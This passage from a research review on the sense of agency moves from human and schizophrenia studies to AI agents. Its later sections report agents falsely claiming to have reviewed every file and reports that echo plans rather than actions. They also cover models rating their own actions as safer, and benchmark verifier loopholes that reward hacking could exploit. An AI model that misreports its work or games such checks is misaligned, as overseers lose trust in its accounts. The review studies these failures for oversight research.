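Patients also make the opposite error of taking other people's actions or unrelated events as their own doing, which Frith's explanation doesn't predict. In one study, 30 patients moved a hand while a screen showed either their own hand or someone else's. Those with hallucinations or delusions of control more often claimed the other person's hand as their own. A study of 24 patients found the same for those with passivity symptoms. In another, 30 patients reported an excessive sense of agency even when the outcome came before their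 action. Yet when 28 patients listened to recorded speech, those with hallucinations and delusions more often mistook their own voice for a stranger's.

Leptourgos and Corlett suggest that one weakness can produce both errors. In their account, the brain combines an immediate feeling of agency, which comes from predicting the movement, with a later judgement that compares possible causes. It gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. A simple version of this is

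$$p = \frac{w_f\,p_f + w_j\,p_j}{w_f + w_j},$$

where $p_f$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities of "I did that" according to the feeling and the judgement, and $w_f$ and $w_j$ are their reliabilities. Suppose a stranger's hand on a screen moves slightly differently from the participant's own. The feeling gives 0.2, but the judgement gives 0.8, because the participant has just moved and the hand looks right. If the feeling is three times as reliable as the judgement, the result is 0.35, and the participant disowns the hand. If the reliabilities are the other way round, the result is 0.65, and the participant claims it.

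When the prediction is unreliable, a patient relies more on what they already believe. Someone who expects to see their own hand will attribute too much to themselves, and someone who suspects outside interference will attribute too little. This could explain the mixed results, but an account that allows either error needs to specify in advance which one a given task will produce.

### A thought at the right moment

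In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley reported an experiment on how healthy people judge their actions afterwards. A participant and a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer around a picture of small objects, stopping it from time to time, while the participant heard occasional words, such as "swan", through headphones. On some trials the partner forced the pointer to stop on the object named in the headphones, and the participant then rated how much they had intended the stop. Participants gave higher ratings when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

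Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer that their thought caused an action when the thought comes shortly before the action (priority), fits it (consistency) and there is no other obvious cause (exclusivity). They called this apparent mental causation. The rule works well in everyday life because people seldom think of an action just before someone else performs it. But priority and consistency are forms of correlation, so the rule fails when an experimenter controls the timing. Similarly, a robot that times its steps by a clock could seem to cause the ticks.

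Participants were also moving the mouse, so their own commands might have contributed to the effect. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* describes a later experiment by Wegner and colleagues that removed this possibility. The participant wore a smock and kept both arms at their sides, while an experimenter reached through the sleeves from behind so that the experimenter's arms looked like the participant's. Participants reported some control over these arms, particularly when they heard instructions for each movement beforehand. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) take such results to mean that people can experience agency without any motor command to copy.

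*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that produced similar effects in people acting alone. They changed people's sense of agency by showing them the word "I" or "me" too briefly to notice, or by showing them the result before they acted. These experiments support the idea that a well-timed thought affects the sense of agency. But they also changed the task, so they don't show whether the shared-pointer result would hold up in an exact repeat.

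### Whether the goal was met

Schreiner and colleagues argue that people judge their agency by whether they got what they wanted, and don't need to predict the results of their movements to do so. To test this, they had sixteen people in each of two experiments move a pen over a tablet, aiming an invisible cursor at a target on a screen. A cloak hid the participants' arms. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the computer showed the wrong colour so that the result disagreed with the movement. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100.

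| Movement | Colour shown | Rating if people compare the colour with their prediction | Rating if people compare the colour with their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |
| Miss | Green | Low | High |

The ratings followed the target's colour. People who had missed felt responsible for a green target the computer had given them, and less responsible for a red one they had earned. The data were more than $10^{116}$ times as probable under the goal account as under the other account in the first experiment, and more than $10^{125}$ times in the second. These Bayes factors compare only two models, so they don't show that the better one is complete.

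The second experiment included larger misses. The estimated effect of a match between movement and colour was 0.62 for misses of up to 40 pixels and 6.85 for misses of 80 to 120 pixels. The effect of getting the intended colour stayed much larger, at about 19 in both cases. Schreiner and colleagues found no additional effect of distance in a separate test, but the increase could still mean that people use their predictions once an error is large enough to notice. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed their errors.

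Other experiments differ on how much goals matter. Charalampaki and colleagues describe a study in which people moved a cursor towards falling targets. The researchers sometimes disturbed the cursor's path or made targets register as touched when they hadn't been. On those trials, people's ratings depended more on how well the cursor followed their hand than on how many targets they seemed to hit. The results may differ because people use whatever evidence they have. The cursor was visible throughout this study, whereas Schreiner and colleagues hid almost everything except the final colour.

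Charalampaki and colleagues had 40 people play a virtual game in which they swung a ball on a rope to hit a target. Participants made two throws and chose the one they had controlled more. In one condition the computer altered the displayed arm movement, and in the other it altered the ball's path. On average, people's confidence in their choices tracked their accuracy equally well in both conditions. But people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well for arm movements were not especially likely to show the same for the ball. Brain recordings also differed between the conditions. The researchers cautiously suggest that people use different processes to judge their control over their body and over outside events. This would fit the earlier evidence that a comparator for bodily movements doesn't automatically extend to the rest of the world.

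### Motives, orders and partners

An illusion of control is a belief that one's actions affect an outcome that depends on chance. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* gives the example of gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, even though the odds are the same. Help from a computer can also make people overestimate their control. In experiments that Schreiner and colleagues describe, people steered a dot towards a target with the arrow keys, and the computer blocked any key press that would have moved the dot the wrong way. This reduced the participants' control over the dot, but they felt more in control because they did better.

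People also tend to claim good outcomes and disown bad ones. This self-serving bias could explain the results with the coloured targets, because a green target was both intended and pleasing. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of intending an outcome from the effect of liking it. Researchers would need to test outcomes that people intend but dislike, or like but don't intend.

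Acting through or for someone else weakens the feeling of agency. Pfister and colleagues had one person press a button to signal a second person to press another button, which produced an outcome. The first person appeared to feel agency over the second person's press, but neither felt agency over the outcome. If people feel this way at work, a manager who gives an order and the employee who carries it out might both feel that they hadn't caused the result.

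*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* replaced the follower with a computer. In the first of two experiments, people pressed either the space bar or one of four arrow keys, and the computer responded with a spoken command. The second used a game to make the outcomes more meaningful. Participants felt agency over the computer's immediate response but had no unreflective feeling of having caused the final outcome. When the experimenters asked, however, participants judged that they had caused it if their instruction was specific and the outcome meaningful.

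People can also feel too much agency in shared tasks. In a study by Obhi and Hall, two people pressed buttons to produce a tone, with one starting and the other following. Only the person who started said they had caused the tone, but an indirect measure suggested that both felt they had. When Obhi and Hall replaced one person with a computer, the remaining participant showed no such feeling but still claimed to have caused the tone if the experimenters told them they had.

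### Problems with measuring the feeling

Many of these studies use intentional binding as their indirect measure. When people act voluntarily and cause an outcome, they tend to perceive the action and the outcome as closer together in time than they were. Leptourgos and Corlett report that the effect reverses when researchers move people's muscles by stimulating the brain with a magnetic field. Binding is useful because participants don't have to say who caused what, so they have less opportunity to flatter themselves.

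Researchers disagree about how well binding measures agency. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* calls it robust. Schreiner and colleagues used ratings instead, because other researchers had recently questioned binding's validity and because it often bears little relation to what people report.

The schizophrenia studies give further reason for doubt because their results conflict. An early experiment with eight patients found stronger binding than in healthy people, which seemed to show an exaggerated sense of agency. In *Dissecting Sense of Agency*, Rossetti, Musco and colleagues (2025) asked 30 patients and 30 healthy people to turn on a light bulb, either by pressing a switch or by letting the switch move their finger, and to estimate the delay before the light came on. The healthy participants showed binding, especially at shorter delays, but the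 patients didn't.

Rossetti and colleagues also had participants estimate the time between two flashes of light, a task that involves no action. Errors on this task affected the difference between the groups, as did hallucinations and delusions. A measure that relies on judging short intervals is therefore hard to interpret in people who perceive time differently. Differences in time perception might also explain some of the conflict with the earlier studies, though those studies tested different patients on different tasks.

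### Rival accounts of the sense of agency

The theory that people weigh several cues is consistent with most of these findings. People who can see their movements clearly can compare them with the movements they predicted, while people whose arm is hidden can rely on whether the target turned green. Well-timed words and other people's statements are also cues. In most versions of the theory, people give less weight to unreliable cues, as in the formula above.

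Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2022), in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, tested whether people allow for unreliable evidence when they rate their agency. Participants moved a hidden finger and watched a virtual hand copy the movement, either at once or after a delay of up to 200 milliseconds. The scene was sometimes bright and sometimes too dim to see well. Longer delays lowered the ratings of 37 of the 40 people in the main analysis, and the ratings fell less steeply in dim light. This difference seems to have arisen because dim light blurred the signal, rather than because people allowed for the poor view. A computational model that made no estimate of the noise fitted the agency ratings better than one that did, whereas people's confidence ratings did reflect such an estimate. The brain might still weigh cues at an earlier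 stage, before the judgement.

*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* sets out an account without this comparison, in which the experience of acting comes from issuing the motor command. People don't have to watch their arm go up to know that they are raising it. This account fits the finding that binding reverses when a magnetic field moves the muscles, because the person has issued no voluntary command. It doesn't explain the smock experiment, in which people felt some control over arms they had sent no command to. Schreiner and colleagues report that typists accept responsibility for errors that a computer has secretly inserted. The account doesn't explain this either, since the typists' own commands were correct.

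Frith applied the comparator to thoughts as well as movements, and many philosophers object to that. Another person can lift someone's arm but cannot change their thoughts as directly, so the brain seems not to need a mechanism that checks whose thoughts they are. Predicting a thought also seems to require already thinking it. Shaun Gallagher and others have therefore argued that thoughts and movements need separate accounts.

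*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* tries to reunite the explanations of agency in thought and in action. It proposes that the sense of agency builds up as a person gradually overcomes prediction errors, as when a walker adjusts to rocky ground. The same process could apply to thinking, because a train of thought can also go off course and come back. This answers the objection that people would have to perceive their thoughts to predict them. Whether the brain uses one mechanism for both thought and action is a separate, empirical question.

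Carruthers defended the comparator partly by arguing that it is hard to say what evidence would count against the cue-weighing theory. Schreiner and colleagues raise the same objection to the comparator, because its defenders can always reply that the predictions were too imprecise to matter in a particular experiment, or that the brain gave them no weight. If a comparator can use feedback outside awareness, as Carruthers argues, it is even harder to refute with ratings. The objection seems fair against both theories. A theory will fit any experiment if its weights can be chosen after the results are known, so the way to test it is to measure how reliable each cue is first and then predict the judgement.

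### Which errors have artificial counterparts

An artificial agent can make a mistake that resembles a human one without sharing its cause, so each supposed counterpart needs its own evidence.

| Human error | Artificial counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One's own movement seems to come from outside | A faulty forward model attributes the agent's effect to the world | Shown in the walking robot RunBot, whose comparator mixed the effect of its own leaning with that of the slope |
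| An event that coincides with one's action seems to result from it | An agent claims a change that keeps time with its actions | Shown in simulation |
| A thought planted beforehand makes an act seem intended | A language model accepts a word that it did not choose | Shown in several language models |
| People claim successes more readily than failures | A model claims successful work more often than failed work | Shown in some language models |
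| Gamblers believe they can influence chance | A model attributes a random result to its own strategy | Shown only in the wording of its answers |
| People feel less responsible when they act on orders | An agent attributes its effects to whoever gave the instruction | Inferred from the human results |

### An agent that claims the wrong weight

People can come to feel that they control a rubber hand if it moves in time with their own hidden hand. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Effect of Prior Knowledge on the Sense of Agency*, Tan (2020) built a simple simulation of this illusion. An agent pushes one of three weights back and forth and has to work out which one it controls. Outside forces it can't observe may move the other two.

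At each moment, the agent calculates how strongly its own force would have to act on each weight to explain that weight's motion. It then alternates between estimating which of these results came from its own force and which from something else, and using that grouping to improve its description of each group. The group it attributes to its own force should show a steady, positive effect and a small prediction error. Tan also gave the agent a prior (a belief it holds before seeing any data) that it controls exactly one weight.

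Tan ran 1,000 trials of 20 seconds in each setting. The table shows how much of the time the agent credited itself with the weight it controlled and with a second weight it didn't control.

| Setting | Correct weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| The weights move differently | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| The same, with more noise in the correct weight's motion | 98.1% | 0.4% |
| The same noise, but the second weight moves in time with the agent's force | 6.5% | 88.7% |
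| The same, but the second weight lags by half a second | 68.6% | 18.4% |

When the second weight moved in time with the agent's pushes, its motion fitted the agent's force better than the noisy motion of the weight the agent was really pushing. The agent had to choose one, and it chose the second weight, which had the smaller prediction error. A delay of half a second made the second weight's motion fit less well, just as delays lower people's ratings of agency.

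The prior makes the agent commit to an answer, which helps only when the evidence favours the right one. It helped in the clear settings. With a simpler method that lacked the prior, the agent judged that it controlled every moving weight nearly all the time. When Tan weakened the prior so that it no longer required the agent to control exactly one weight, the agent's success in the noisy but clear setting fell from 98.1% to 68.1%. In the misleading setting, weakening the prior reduced the time spent on the wrong weight from 88.7% to 42.5%, but the time spent on the right one stayed at around 8%.

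The agent's force followed a fixed rhythm, so the agent never tested whether it was moving the second weight. If it had stopped pushing for a few seconds, the second weight would have kept moving. Pausing in this way is the method of learning by doing nothing described earlier in this report, and people in a rubber-hand experiment could use it too.

### A word that the model did not choose

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles the one with the shared pointer (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). A model reads a sentence, and the user asks for the first word that comes to mind. The experimenter then writes the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread", which developers call prefilling. When the user asks whether the model meant to say "bread", it usually replies that the word was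 an accident.

Lindsey then changed the model's internal activity. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that goes with a particular word, and add that pattern themselves. Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. The model now replied that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

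Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the matching pattern made Claude Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to call the word an accident, but only when Lindsey added it in layers slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that interference alone didn't produce the effect. Adding the matching pattern after the prefilled word had no similar effect. These comparisons correspond to Wegner and Wheatley's conditions of consistency and priority, since the planted "thought" has to fit the word and come before it.

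The result suggests that the model seems to check the word against a record, in its earlier activity, of what it was about to say, as well as rereading the conversation to work out what it would probably have said. This check compares an intended output with an actual one, so it is closer to the goal account of human agency than to a forward model of the outside world. It can show that a word wasn't the model's own, but it will give the wrong answer if the record is false. Lindsey describes these abilities as unreliable and notes that models never encounter such artificial patterns in training.

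*Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a simpler version of the task, in which the model only has to report whether someone has added a pattern. The model answered that no pattern had been added, even though its middle layers contained clear signs of having detected one, which faded in the last layers. The paper reports that giving the model accurate information about how such introspection could work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Unlike Ye's small network, which could predict the effects of its actions without keeping a readable record of having acted, this model had a readable record of the added pattern that its answers didn't reflect.

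### Claiming and disowning whole pieces of work

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise longer passages as their own. They did this without altering the models' internal activity. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice, presented it as the model's own, and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

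Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mislabeled its own text as inserted. It often went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, including in 28% of cases where the false text was in an earlier turn of the conversation. Some patients with schizophrenia similarly correct their movements normally but can't report the mismatch they are correcting. The model may not have detected anything in these cases, though, because a strong enough preference would return anyway.

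Wang and colleagues also used records of models attempting to fix real software. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini claimed successful attempts as their own more often than failed ones. This resembles the self-serving bias, but it might also be a reasonable guess by a model that expects to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some models relied on superficial signs. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed its answers substantially.

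Illusions of control are harder to establish. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models play simulated slot machines and searched their explanations for 30 expressions that human gamblers use, such as mentions of a winning strategy or of beating the machine. It found examples of models inferring patterns from a few results. Models learn from text written by people, including gamblers, so the phrases alone don't show that a model's bets depend on believing it can influence the machine. A better test would compare bets the model starts against bets someone else starts, at the same odds.

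A model that correctly identifies its own action may still rate it too favorably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) asked models to evaluate actions, including some taken while operating a computer. The models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed it was theirs than when they saw the same action without that information. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weaker for those that a person or another model had written. If a designer based an impact penalty on an agent's own account, the agent might deny causing the damage, or accept responsibility but understate the harm.

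## Keeping records of which changes a software agent made

A language-model agent acts by writing requests, such as one to delete a calendar entry. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result. The harness can keep an exact copy of every request, which resembles an animal's efference copy except that it lasts and other people can read it. Many databases and file systems can also label a change with the account that made it. With such a provenance record, an investigator can look up who made a change instead of inferring it from a prediction.

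Investigators also need evidence from the stored data, because a record of a command doesn't establish its effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries what the agent receives back, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. The two can differ, for instance when a server makes a change but its reply gets lost.

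### Comparing the data before and after a run

The simplest check is to copy the data before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then list the differences. If nothing else writes to the data, they would have stayed the same had the agent done nothing, so the starting state is also the inaction baseline and every difference is the agent's effect.

Simulated software for testing agents usually meets this condition. A program called a verifier checks whether the agent made the changes the task required and, ideally, whether it made any others. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the verifiers in two widely used benchmarks detect these extra changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena sets browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich took correct solutions, added one unrequested change to each,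 and checked the stored data separately to confirm that the change had happened.

In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks. The tests passed 39 of these runs, and a separate check confirmed a duplicate write in 6 of them. In the other 33, the repeat added no write that the check could count. In three of the 6 confirmed duplicates, the task was to request money from each coworker who still owed a share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, but the version with the repeated write sent four. The tests matched each request to a coworker but did not count the requests, so they missed the second request to the same person. The other three runs added a song to a queue twice. After Abrich added a count to the tests, they rejected all 6 duplicates and still accepted the 6 correct runs.

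In WorkArena, Abrich filled in a form field that the task didn't mention. Of 84 planned comparisons, 48 failed for technical reasons, and in the other 36 the verifier passed the run with the extra change. WorkArena has a script that is meant to catch this by setting a flag when a field outside the task changes. But the script keeps the flag in the web page, so the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. Calling the verifier after every field entry caught some of the extra changes, but missed the 8 that the agent made in a text or reference field just before submitting. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 runs with an extra change in that test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

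Abrich designed the changes after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the loopholes exist but not how often agents make such changes. In 29 of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, agents repeated the request unprompted, although all 29 runs failed the tests. The loophole could matter in training because three published reinforcement learning methods calculate rewards from AppWorld's tests and would give the run with the duplicate request the same reward as the correct run.

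Counting payment requests closes only one loophole, just as a penalty for broken vases covers only one kind of damage. Abrich tested the repair on an earlier run in which an agent given the song-queue task also started playing music, and the run passed the repaired tests. Abrich suggests comparing the whole final state with the expected one, and perhaps adding a side-effect penalty to the reward based on the difference. The designer would have to allow for fields that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and for tasks with several acceptable results.

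### When others change the same data

Comparing data before and after an agent acts becomes unreliable when other people or agents are working on the same data. Suppose an agent reads a calendar that shows a meeting at two o'clock. A colleague then moves the meeting to three and deletes an old entry. The agent, still working from what it read, saves the meeting at two. Someone comparing the calendar before and after would see only the missing entry and wrongly attribute the deletion to the agent. They would also miss that the agent had undone the colleague's change to the meeting time.

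Common tools allow this kind of overwriting. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line coding agents. Under all three, a write through the operating system's shell replaced another program's simultaneous edit. The built-in writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did the same, while Claude Code's blocked the write if the file had changed since the agent read it. In 99 valid runs with real models, however, the model always preserved the other edit, by rereading the file or appending to it. The paper concludes that models usually make up for the lack of a built-in check for changes.

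One solution is to give each agent its own copy of the data and merge the copies afterwards. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that many live systems, including production databases, can't be copied this way. It also describes a failure that author labels alone would not explain. One agent repairs a running service while another sets up a test copy of it, using a version number it read before the repair. Both agents do what they were asked, but the test copy no longer matches the service. The labels show that the second agent wrote the outdated version number, but not that the number was right when the agent read it.

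Explaining such failures requires recording what each agent read. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording a footprint for each task, meaning everything the task reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. In their example, several agents update a large program in parallel. One deletes an attribute that another agent's code still reads, and two others edit the same test file, so one edit silently replaces the other. Every agent completes its part, but the combined program fails its tests.

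Mraz and colleagues gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies and put the conflicting tasks in order. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing the tasks one by one. It is harder to know what a language model has read than what a database query has, because anything in the model's input might affect its actions. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything the agent receives through its task instructions and tool calls.

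### When an agent cannot tell whether its write took effect

If an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer and receives no reply, repeating the request may charge the customer twice, while not repeating it may mean the customer is never charged. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies this problem with LIMBO, a benchmark of six simulated services that handle billing, email, support tickets and similar work. LIMBO introduces twelve kinds of fault and grades each run against a ledger of what the services actually did. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and told the agents to perform every action exactly once.

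The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted but reported a server error | An error | 8% |
| The service acted 90 seconds after receiving the request | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

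When a service's reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked the service's records, found the charge and did not repeat it. Two weaker models caused duplicate charges in 18% of these cases. Checking the records works like a comparator, which compares the expected result of an action with the actual one. The check fails when the result appears late, much as a touch people produce themselves feels less like their own when it is delayed.

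Li proves that no policy based only on checking can solve the problem of late requests. Imagine two worlds in which the request times out. In one it never takes effect, and in the other it takes effect after a delay $\delta$. An agent that reliably completes the task in the first world must resend the request within some time $T$. If the service's records lag behind events by $\lambda$, and

$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

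the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds when it resends. It therefore resends in the second world too, and the service acts twice.

Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a rule that waited 120 seconds before checking got the correct result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour was correct in 84% of episodes, which averaged about 50 simulated minutes.

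A better solution is to attach a unique key to each write. The service stores the keys it receives and carries out at most one write per key, so a repeated request doesn't make the change twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and an approximate time. The agent or harness should calculate the key once and reuse it, because recalculating it later could give a different key.

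In LIMBO's original version, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then made the other services accept keys and reran four of the models. The models attached keys in 98% of episodes that had a fault. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. None of the 432 late requests that agents sent again with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again.

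Keys also help an agent identify its own changes when several agents share a service. Checking the service's records can show that a matching charge exists, but another agent may have made it. If the service stores the key with the charge, the agent can tell that the charge came from its own request.

Some services will never accept keys, so a record should allow for uncertain outcomes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a harness that logs each intended write before sending it. If the program crashes before receiving the outcome, the harness marks the write as unknown. It may then request a receipt if the service offers one, but it must not treat the write as having had no effect or blindly resend the request.

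### Following a change back to an agent

An agent's tool log may show only that it ran a script. The script can start other programs and write files that still other programs read later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a tracker that follows these connections from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It gives the agent's process a mark and passes the mark along whenever one process or file influences another. If an event leads from item $i$ to item $j$, the mark $\tau$ (1 for marked, 0 for unmarked) changes according to

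$$\tau_j^{\text{new}} = \tau_j \lor \tau_i,$$

so $j$ has the mark afterwards if either of them had it before. In the test by Cui and colleagues, the mark travelled as follows.

1. The agent starts a script. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. The script writes a temporary file. A marked process passes the mark to any file it writes.
3. The script renames the file. The mark stays, because the tracker attaches it to the file itself and not to its name.
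4. A separate monitoring script, which the agent did not start, launches a small program that reads the renamed file. A process that reads a marked file receives the mark.
5. The small program ends. The tracker passes its mark to the monitoring script that launched it.
6. The tracker can now connect a later entry in the monitoring script's log file to the agent.

The tracker also records each of these links, so an investigator who finds the entry in the log file can trace it back through the monitoring script, the small program, the renamed file and the agent's script to the agent. Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each of two versions of the tracker on two types of computer, and recovered the whole chain every time. An ordinary log of the agent's activity covered the chain only until the unrelated monitoring script took over. The tracker slowed a demanding workload by 0.2% to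 3.5%.

This was a single prepared scenario. The rules can also attribute too much to the agent. A parent process receives the mark when a marked child ends, even if it never uses the child's output. Under the rules, a backup program that reads one file written by the agent would also mark every file it writes afterwards. The tracker misses other connections, such as data that programs exchange through shared memory, pipes or the network. It can also lose a file's mark when the computer restarts.

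Even a complete record of an agent's changes does not measure how much difference the agent made. Suppose the agent deletes a temporary file at noon that a cleanup program would have deleted at midnight. The record correctly shows that the agent deleted the file, but by the next morning the deletion has made no difference. An investigator needs the record to find out who acted first, as with the robot that knocked over the vase just before a gust, but a designer who wants to penalise the agent's impact also needs to know what the cleanup program would have done.

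The record also has to be trustworthy. *Ring-0 by Default* found that the coding agents it tested write their own session transcripts, and that the tools later reload these without checking whether anyone has altered them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found few systems reported to have tamper-evident logs. Keeping the log outside the agent's control solves part of this problem, but Zhang notes that even a complete local record cannot prove that an outside service did what it reported.

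### What the records leave out

Suppose an agent turns down the heating in an empty building, and a pipe freezes and bursts overnight. The log correctly records which agent issued the heating command and when, but it doesn't record the burst pipe. Someone has to use knowledge about pipes and the weather to connect the burst to the command.

Software can also carry an agent's effects outside the logged system. After an agent sends an email, the sender's log usually won't show who forwarded it. Zhang acknowledges that Agent libOS can control which recipients get sensitive data but can't stop a trusted recipient from passing it on. If a manager reads an agent's mistaken sales summary and cancels an order, the database will record that the manager cancelled it. That record is correct, but the manager might not have cancelled the order without the summary, so the cancellation may still be part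 of the agent's effect.

Omissions leave no entry in a log. If an agent fails to renew a website's security certificate, the site stops working, but no log contains a harmful command. An investigator can find an omission only by comparing the record with a statement of what the agent should have done. Verifiers are good at finding omissions when the task provides that statement. In Abrich's audit, verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work, and the other 9 were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value.

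### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

When several agents work together, the log may show exactly who wrote each message without showing whose mistake ruined the result. Researchers have begun to train and prompt language models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step, a task they call failure attribution. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting that step and letting the run continue would have led to success, and notes that several steps in one run can meet this definition. Naming only one of them leaves out any responsibility the agents share, which the degree of responsibility discussed earlier is meant to measure.

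The benchmarks also use different rules to choose among such steps. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, accepts it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the earliest step that introduced an error nobody repaired, so they would blame the first agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they would blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. Both rules are reasonable, but an agent penalised under one might not be penalised under the other.

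Methods for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure perform moderately well on short runs and poorly on long ones. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested several methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. The paper's own method starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated content back through the log. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it named the right agent in about 70% of cases and the right step in 46%. The model had the correct answer to each task, which investigators of a real failure often won't have.

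LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the responsible role in 51.1% of the runs and the exact step in 24.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time. These tests used a smaller model and different tasks, so the length of the runs may not fully explain the gap. People also found the task difficult. Two annotators who independently examined the same run agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3%.

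Chen and colleagues found that failures were easier to trace when logs contained the agents' inputs and a description of the system as well as the agents' outputs. Compared with logs of outputs alone, the fuller logs raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent at fault and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step. An agent's output can look wrong when the agent correctly followed a bad instruction, and a reader can tell this only by seeing the input. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy further, but only to 33%.

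### Reports that do not match the log

Most users read the summary an agent writes when it finishes, rather than its logs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such summaries with records of what the agents had done. They asked agents using twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software repository or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough to fit in each model's input. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line of it that appeared nowhere else.

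The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. In about 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in about 27%, its report didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

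*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a useful summary leaves out routine steps such as opening files. More worryingly, the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

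Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were false. The language model judging the claims accepted 66 of a sample of 99, while a human reader accepted 36, so they drew no conclusion from that measure. Smyth and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty. They used the tool records to determine which files the agent had read, and used a language model only to interpret the report.

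An agent can also give a false report because it doesn't know what happened. In LIMBO, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only an ordinary success message. This error would show up in the service's ledger but not in the agent's own transcript.

### What a forward model can add to the log

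A log can record an effect only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action can't be undone. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. If such actions are equally rare elsewhere, it could be practical to predict the effects of each one slowly and carefully before the agent acts.

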